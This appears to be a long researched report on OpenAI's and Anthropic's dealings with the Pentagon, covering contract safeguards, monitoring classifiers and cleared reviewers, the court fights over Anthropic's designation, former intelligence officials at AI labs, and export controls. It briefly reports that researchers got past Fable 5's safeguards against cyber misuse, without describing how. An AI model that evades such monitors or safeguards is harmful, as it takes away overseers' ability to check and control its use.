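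OpenAI describes several safeguards meant to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety stack around them, including classifiers it can update, and says it keeps "full discretion" over that stack. Cleared engineers help the military use the system, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

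The cloud-only rule is an obstacle to fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon that loses its connection also loses access to the model. OpenAI argues that the rule makes such weapons impossible, but a model in a data centre can still help choose targets for a weapon somewhere else.

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy itself, in Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons cites the January 2023 edition of the directive, but the sentence about human control gives no date. This could matter soon,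 because in June the president ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced additions to the contract on 2 March. The system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department accepts that this rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that work for those agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract.

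The clause on purchased data is stricter than the Pentagon's reading of the law. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone-location data without a warrant, and that Pentagon lawyers approved. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, had told a member of the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data at scale. If OpenAI and the Pentagon can disagree about such a basic legal question, a promise to stay within the law does little to establish which uses are ruled out.

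Critics concentrated on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that they would let the department do what it liked and then call it an accident. American agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and they describe this collection as "incidental". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even use the word "surveillance" for compiling files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

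Carson also doubted that the contract contains the NSA exclusion, because the exclusion would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work, for instance on the war with Iran. OpenAI has published the wording of the two surveillance clauses but not this one. The newsletter writer Jack Poulson reports that OpenAI had an active contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so that contract doesn't break the promise. But Cyber Command and the NSA have long shared a commander, and an outsider would struggle to tell work for one from work for the other.

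### What a cleared researcher could see

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters asks ChatGPT to sort a large set of phone-location records, and OpenAI's classifier flags the request. A cleared safety researcher at OpenAI can review it only if the classifier keeps a record, the record reaches a system the researcher is allowed to use, and the researcher has the required clearance and any additional approval needed for compartmented information. The military must also agree that reviewing such requests is part of the researcher's job, because access to classified information requires a need to know.

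OpenAI has not said whether these conditions hold. The version of the contract dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which may well cover them, but the government blacked out the whole section before releasing the document to The Intercept. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

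If OpenAI's staff can read what the classifiers flag, they have an advantage over Anthropic's in checking how the government uses the models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a monitor that gave each request to Anthropic's government models a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

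Even a researcher who could read the analyst's whole request would lack most of the relevant facts. Whether the work is lawful depends on whose phones are in the data, how the agency got the records and what it intends to do with the results. Similarly, in weapons work, a request to rank possible targets looks the same whether an officer later examines each one or approves the whole list in seconds. The contract's limits depend on words such as "intentionally" and "independently". To apply them, the researcher would usually have to ask the military about its intentions and about human review, so the check would not be independent of the military.

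OpenAI's engineers may learn more about the purpose of the work than its researchers do. The February contract lets the company place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands and their units abroad. Someone who sits beside the users and fixes their problems will hear what they are trying to do. But the contract describes the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system, which is different from auditing it. They also need the command's goodwill to do that job, so they have a reason not to look for violations.

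The researchers' role is vaguer. OpenAI doesn't explain which "loop" they are in. They could be reviewing flagged requests, approving new uses or just advising the engineers. The post also says they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like fixing the model than inspecting operations. OpenAI hasn't said how many researchers will do this. In a department with millions of staff, any review by people would have to rely on small samples or on requests the classifiers flagged.

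### Whom the researcher could tell

A researcher who found a violation would still be bound by the nondisclosure agreement that every cleared person signs. Inside OpenAI, the researcher could share the details only with cleared colleagues who needed them for their work. That would rule out most of the company's safety staff and any director whom the board had formally excluded from classified information. Outside the company, the researcher could go to the military's lawyers, the Pentagon's inspector general or, through set procedures, the intelligence committees in Congress, but telling a journalist could be a crime.

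Most of these routes send a report back to the department it concerns. The former Pentagon official wondered whether even a one-star general could report an abuse of OpenAI's systems without the defence secretary reassigning them. A contractor's employee has less standing than a general, and the department can withdraw the access the employee needs to check how it uses the models.

Altman told staff at a meeting in early March that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth would hold ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

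### What the company could do next

OpenAI could complain to the department, tighten its classifiers to block similar requests, or end the contract. A complaint needs the department's cooperation, and a presidential directive has since made the other two options harder.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this to mean that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own.

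OpenAI's safety stack is hard to reconcile with this rule. A classifier that blocks a request prevents a use, and a stricter classifier arguably changes the system. The stack could comply if the government approved the classifiers in advance and each update after that. OpenAI would still run the stack but would no longer have "full discretion" over it. It could also struggle to tighten a filter in response to something its staff had seen, because the department whose conduct prompted the change would have to approve it.

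The memorandum instructs agencies, so it doesn't by itself change OpenAI's contract. The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon has since changed that contract to match. More detailed rules may be in a classified annex, which was due within 90 days under the memorandum. The public text requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Waivers can last no longer than a year.

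The government has a serious reason for the rule. A commander in the middle of an operation has to know the software will keep working. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and it forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts in both parties have long favoured this kind of human accountability, but that it works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do.

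### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had already loosened its terms considerably for the military. By January 2026, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that no human controls. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the terms were in force.

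The dispute began in autumn 2025, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted permission "for all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what is essential to national security.

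Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth announced the designation on social media the next day and signed it on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

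Michael's memo also shows how the government may react when a company asks how its model is used. One reason Michael gave was that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use" of Claude during active military operations. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. A cleared OpenAI researcher would therefore have reason to be cautious about asking a similar question.

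Michael also had a more practical objection. He stated in a declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. No commander would want to depend on that in a crisis. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

The war with Iran showed the weakness of Anthropic's approach. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Using Claude there would not necessarily have broken the contract, since the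 terms did not forbid targeting with a human in control. But Anthropic can't check whether a human was in control if it can't find out whether Claude was used at all.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic in California and set aside the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin held that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond, but wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

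On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

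That reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. If training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, then running and updating a filter that blocks them seems an even clearer case. OpenAI is in less danger mainly because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, so the government has had no reason to use the law against it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. In her view, the law covers intentional and deceptive acts, which do not include openly stating a contract term.

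On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in effect. Lin's ruling was also still in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

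### Staff on the inside or limits in the contract

OpenAI's approach has the advantage of working while the model is in use. A filter can stop a request as it arrives, but a contract term can be enforced only after someone discovers a breach, which may never happen on a classified network. Engineers on site can also warn a headquarters that the model is bad at a particular task before anyone relies on it. Preventing honest mistakes is probably the most useful thing cleared staff can do, because they can do it without confronting anyone or leaking information.

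Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. Amodei wrote the memo on the day OpenAI, a rival, took over Anthropic's business, so the label proves little. A stronger argument against OpenAI's approach is that the company gave up most of the grounds on which its staff could object. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, so it can object only to uses that are unlawful or that fall under a few narrow clauses. The department's lawyers will normally decide which uses those are, and they have facts that OpenAI's researchers lack.

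Anthropic's prohibitions were easier to understand and didn't depend on the government's view of the law. They could also have had some effect without any monitoring. Military lawyers and contracting officers follow contract terms every day, and an officer uneasy about an order could have pointed to the prohibitions. Judges, journalists and members of Congress could argue about the limits because they were public, while OpenAI's oversight terms are still secret.

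The strongest objection to Anthropic's approach is that it gives a private company a say over decisions that belong to a democratic government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, says in a statement from the institute that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". People far less friendly to the administration share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility.

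Anthropic could reply that it has no veto if the government can replace it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. But switching suppliers takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and part of that period fell during a war.

Nguyen would have Congress write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into defence and intelligence legislation. A law would bind every supplier, and the department could not change it by revising a directive. Someone would still have to check that the military obeyed the law. The committees that oversee the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already have cleared staff, who can request records and question officials without putting a company's contract at risk.

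## What do former intelligence officials do at AI companies?

Former intelligence officials at AI companies mostly protect the business from spies or help it deal with the government. Few can make important decisions. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, has a vote on OpenAI's board and sits on the committee that can delay its model releases. Others advise without voting, or investigate leaks and suppliers. The public record doesn't link any one of them to a decision about a model, a release or a contract.

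### Nakasone and OpenAI's safety committee

Paul Nakasone ran the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks, for almost six years before retiring in early 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2024) said it chose him for his knowledge of cybersecurity, since the company has to protect its training computers, model weights and customer data from attackers. It also expected him to help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks. He was already leading a national defence institute at Vanderbilt University, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

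After former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, Edward Snowden wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products." Snowden, who leaked documents about the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, thought there could be only one reason to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024), apparently meaning surveillance. OpenAI holds the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and the NSA is best known for collecting private communications.

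Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other three members were a technology executive, a former general counsel of Sony, and Nakasone. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the committee.

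Nakasone cannot stop a model alone, and outsiders don't know how he has voted. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted or changed a release. He cited the confidentiality of its proceedings, which is a company rule unrelated to classification.

### What a director can tell colleagues who are not cleared

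The nondisclosure agreement that cleared people sign still binds them after they leave government, so a former official on a company's board may not share classified information with directors who lack clearances. Suppose a director knows from classified reports that a foreign intelligence service has tampered with equipment the company is about to buy. The director may not tell the uncleared directors or drop hints, and may not even confirm a newspaper story about it, because leaked information remains classified. The director may not tell a cleared colleague either, unless that colleague needs the information for classified work.

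The director can still ask the agency that owns the information to brief the company's cleared security staff, or to release an unclassified version. They can also use public evidence to argue for a closer look at the supplier. If none of that works, they can vote against the purchase without giving the classified reason, or abstain.

The rest of the board then has to decide how much weight to give an unexplained warning. Directors have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets them rely in good faith on committees and experts, but a board that acted only on an unexplained warning would have little evidence to show a court if shareholders sued. Formally excluding the uncleared directors from classified information doesn't solve this, because they still have to vote on the purchase.

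Officials normally lose access to classified information when they leave their posts, so what they know goes out of date. Nakasone would learn new secrets only if the government gave him access again, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention a clearance. He also owes OpenAI confidentiality, so he would need the company's permission to tell former NSA colleagues what an unreleased model can do.

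### Anthropic's trustees and advisers

At Anthropic, the most powerful outsiders are the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board. The company's share prospectus lists national security among the trustees' fields of expertise. The trustee who best fits that description is Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Anthropic, he worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

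In October 2026 the trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Much of JASON's work is classified, so Stubbs may face the same limits as a cleared director. The other two trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of the four made a career in intelligence.

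The directors the trustees chose didn't either. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust fills four of the seven board seats, and by October it had given three of them to Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions.

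Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. The council's eleven members are to suggest uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, strengthen the company's partnerships with government and help develop industry standards, but the announcement gives them no vote. Three had held senior intelligence posts: David Cohen as deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber as the NSA's head of cybersecurity and Christopher Fonzone as the top lawyer to the Director of National Intelligence. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, had sat on the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. The rest came mostly from Congress, the Pentagon and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

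Fontaine, who helps choose most of Anthropic's board, was on that first list too. He was therefore also helping the company expand its government work, which the board has to supervise.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in a lucrative market. According to New India Abroad, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council at the time.

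Other technology companies have given senior posts to people from national security. Amazon put another former NSA director, Keith Alexander, on its board in 2020. In 2025 Meta gave a board seat to Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, and Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, a former White House homeland security adviser, to run its global affairs. xAI's parent, SpaceX, had earlier recruited Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired Air Force general.

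### Security staff

The former officials with the most direct effect on employees probably work in corporate security. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported these hires in November 2026, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. The account does not give the number of CIA hires or their duties.

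Job data from Revelio Labs suggest that counterintelligence hiring at AI companies is growing rapidly. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. But the figures count people by their current jobs, not their previous employers, so they do not show how many are former intelligence officials.

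OpenAI's vacancy for a senior global security investigator gives an idea of the work. The investigator looks for insider threats in computer logs, access records and interviews, reviews suppliers, and works with the company's lawyers and sometimes the police. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares this with a similar OpenAI job from early 2024. The company wanted three years' experience for the earlier job and offered $140,000 to $275,000, but now wants at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

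Protecting a company's own secrets doesn't require a security clearance. OpenAI may want an investigator who has one so that they can hear classified warnings about foreign spies, or because it shows that the government has already vetted the applicant. The investigator can open a case and recommend action, but according to Huxiu, security teams have no veto and find it hard to restrain executives.

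### From the companies into the Army

Some technology executives have moved the other way, from industry into part-time military service. On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four of them as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), named for their unit, describes them as senior advisers on "targeted projects". Task & Purpose called the rank unusually high for a direct commission.

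The Army hoped to inspire others in the industry to "serve without leaving their careers", as quoted in 1A's *Why The U.S. Army Made Four Tech Executives Lieutenant Colonels* (2025). This creates a conflict of interest, because Weil could advise the Army while his employer sold AI to the military. Criminal law bars reserve officers on duty from handling particular matters that affect their employer's finances, but the ban usually doesn't cover general advice about which technologies the Army needs. OpenAI received its Pentagon prototype contract within weeks of the ceremony, but there is no sign that Weil's commission helped. A different part of the Pentagon awarded the contract, and three of OpenAI's rivals received one too.

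Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, spoke at the ceremony, as a photograph in SOFX's *Army Taps Tech Executives from Palantir, Meta, and OpenAI* (2025) shows. In November 2026 he joined OpenAI as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI created the post for him to advise on AI for national and cyber security, especially among America's allies, and to explain to its teams what security institutions need. He may be less useful inside the Pentagon, which he had left in September after months of tension with Hegseth, according to Constantin's *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (2026). Federal law also bars former officials of his rank from lobbying their old department for a time, though it generally lets them advise an employer.

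### The case for and against

The best argument for hiring former intelligence officials is that AI companies are targets. Ma reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. A former FBI or CIA officer may have spent years studying how foreign intelligence services recruit employees, a subject few software engineers know.

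The companies also need people who know which agency to call. Military investigators say they help companies guard against spies, but some executives told DiMolfetta that the help is often one-sided (*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, 2026). A former official can at least ask the right agency for a warning the company can use.

Conflicts of interest are easier to document than any effect on surveillance. When Anthropic announced its council, Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company, and another member, former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan, was on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Two other members sat on a commission that advises Congress on China, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Washington treats its Chinese competitors. These ties do not prove that anyone misused a position, but Anthropic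 did not explain in its announcement how it handles such conflicts.

Money may also explain some of the hiring. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) describes contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as lifelines for AI companies whose market values are at risk of falling. Former officials who help win these contracts could make a company more reluctant to turn any down.

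Critics also fear that people from the military and intelligence agencies will teach AI companies to see the world as a contest between states, but some of the companies' leaders already saw it that way. When Fontaine joined Anthropic's trust, Dario Amodei said he had "long believed" that democracies must lead in AI. Anthropic may have chosen Fontaine because he shared that view.

### Can any decision be traced to them?

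OpenAI's 2024 security changes come closest to a decision that can be traced to a former intelligence official. Nakasone's committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's practices, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations that September. OpenAI said that, as part of these changes, it was pursuing more "internal information segmentation", which means letting each employee see less of the company's work, and adding staff to watch for attacks around the clock. Both ideas would be familiar to a former NSA director like Nakasone, but the recommendations came from the whole committee, and many companies with valuable secrets take the same measures without a former NSA director.

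There is no public evidence that Nakasone helped the NSA get data from OpenAI, which was the fear behind Snowden's attack on his appointment. This is only mildly reassuring, because a secret arrangement would be hard to see from outside. Still, the government has long had legal powers to demand data from American companies in secret without the help of a friendly board member.

The companies' dealings with the Pentagon don't show a clear influence either. OpenAI, with Nakasone on its board, accepted the military's terms in February 2026. Anthropic refused them, although its advisory council included a former acting defence secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity chief. Anthropic was on bad terms with the Pentagon within six months of forming the council.

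## Who is kept off frontier work?

Two sets of rules can keep researchers who are not US citizens away from work at American AI companies. Clearance rules reserve classified work almost entirely for citizens, and permanent residents can't hold a clearance. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens and restrict only "foreign persons", but they can also apply to unclassified technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export rules to an Anthropic model that was already on public sale, and some of the company's employees lost the right to use it.

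### Citizenship and classified work

A non-citizen cannot get a security clearance, but Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, lets agencies give non-citizens limited access to classified information for a particular project. For contractors, this access requires a limited access authorization. An agency may grant one only in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs someone's unusual skill and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information. The government must also be willing to release the information to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life.

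This exception for foreign citizens is of little use to an AI company, because much of the classified work the company wants is for intelligence agencies, which the exception does not cover. A British specialist might qualify for a Secret-level project at the Pentagon if nobody else could do the job. A Chinese citizen has almost no chance, because the United States would not release the material to China.

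Naturalised citizens can apply for clearances on the same terms as people born in the country, and a second passport does not automatically disqualify them. But adjudicators consider foreign influence, so having parents in Beijing, for example, may lengthen a citizen's investigation.

### Foreign persons and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology that could also have military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology. Under both, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. People on work or student visas are therefore foreign persons, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

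If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, even if the code never leaves the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the Commerce Department's EAR assign the export to the foreign person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The State Department's ITAR are stricter and count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. Sharing controlled technology with a researcher who gave up a Chinese passport to become Canadian is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and China under the ITAR.

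### Three colleagues

Suppose a team includes a US citizen, a French citizen with a green card (permanent residence) and an Indian citizen on an H-1B work visa.

| Work | Citizen | Permanent resident | Visa holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified deployment | Yes, with a clearance and a need to know | No, except rarely with a limited access authorization | No, except rarely with a limited access authorization |
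| The company's own weapons-related evaluation | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the model may produce; may need an export licence |
| Export-controlled model | Yes | Yes | Only with a licence or an exemption |

On a classified deployment, only the citizen can expect to work inside the secure site, and only after getting a clearance. The other two can write unclassified software for a cleared colleague to install there, but export rules may limit which software the visa holder can see.

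The evaluation is harder to judge in advance, because its status under the export rules depends on the model's answers. The team might ask an unreleased model for help making a chemical weapon, to find out how dangerous its answers are. An answer that only repeats a published textbook is not controlled, but showing the visa holder unpublished know-how that the export rules cover could be an export to India. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how AI companies can keep employing foreign researchers, warns that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it, even if the model is uncontrolled. If the government supplies classified test material, the clearance rules also apply, and the permanent resident has to leave the room too.

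Clearances are irrelevant to who can work on an export-controlled model. Citizens and permanent residents can use it in the company's American offices without a clearance, but visa holders need a licence even to help build it. Location also matters, because sending a controlled item abroad can require a licence even if the recipient is American.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 had safeguards intended to stop the general public from using those abilities.

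Amazon researchers found a way past them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

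The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This passage, quoted in Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, expressly includes deemed exports. The requirement was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

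The Commerce Department regularly sends such notices, known as "is informed" letters, because they take effect immediately and need no public rulemaking. They normally concern sales to particular customers, such as Chinese firms seeking chipmaking equipment. A licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A British researcher ordinarily needs an export licence much less often than a Chinese one, but the June letter treated them alike.

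The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the provision before. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Reuters story, which the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

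Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers. It called the order a misunderstanding. In the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

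David Sacks, an adviser to the president, however, said the technique enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. An administration official told Axios the government had first tried to get the company to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

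The reasons officials gave publicly concerned customers, foreign spies and a fault in the safeguards, not Anthropic's own employees. Foreign staff were most likely included because the standard wording of export controls covers deemed exports, so it applies to a foreign colleague in the same office as much as to a buyer abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that restrictions on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

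### What happened inside Anthropic

The fullest account of that evening comes from the New York Times, as quoted by longform.social. Managers were told to prepare customers for a possible interruption. Employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a serious vulnerability. They shared conflicting news reports in private chats, and engineers wondered whether the order would spoil the company's plan to go public.

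That account does not describe how the restriction affected visa holders in the middle of a project. Just Security reports that Anthropic stopped its foreign-person employees from using both models. The number of people affected and the work they had to stop are not public. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so the affected staff could continue some of their work.

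Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

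For the next four days, a visa holder at Anthropic could therefore legally use Mythos 5, which the company had considered too dangerous for the public, but apparently not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Lutnick had also exempted the foreign staff as a group, and the published wording doesn't make the exemption conditional on vetting. This is further evidence that foreign staff were not the main worry.

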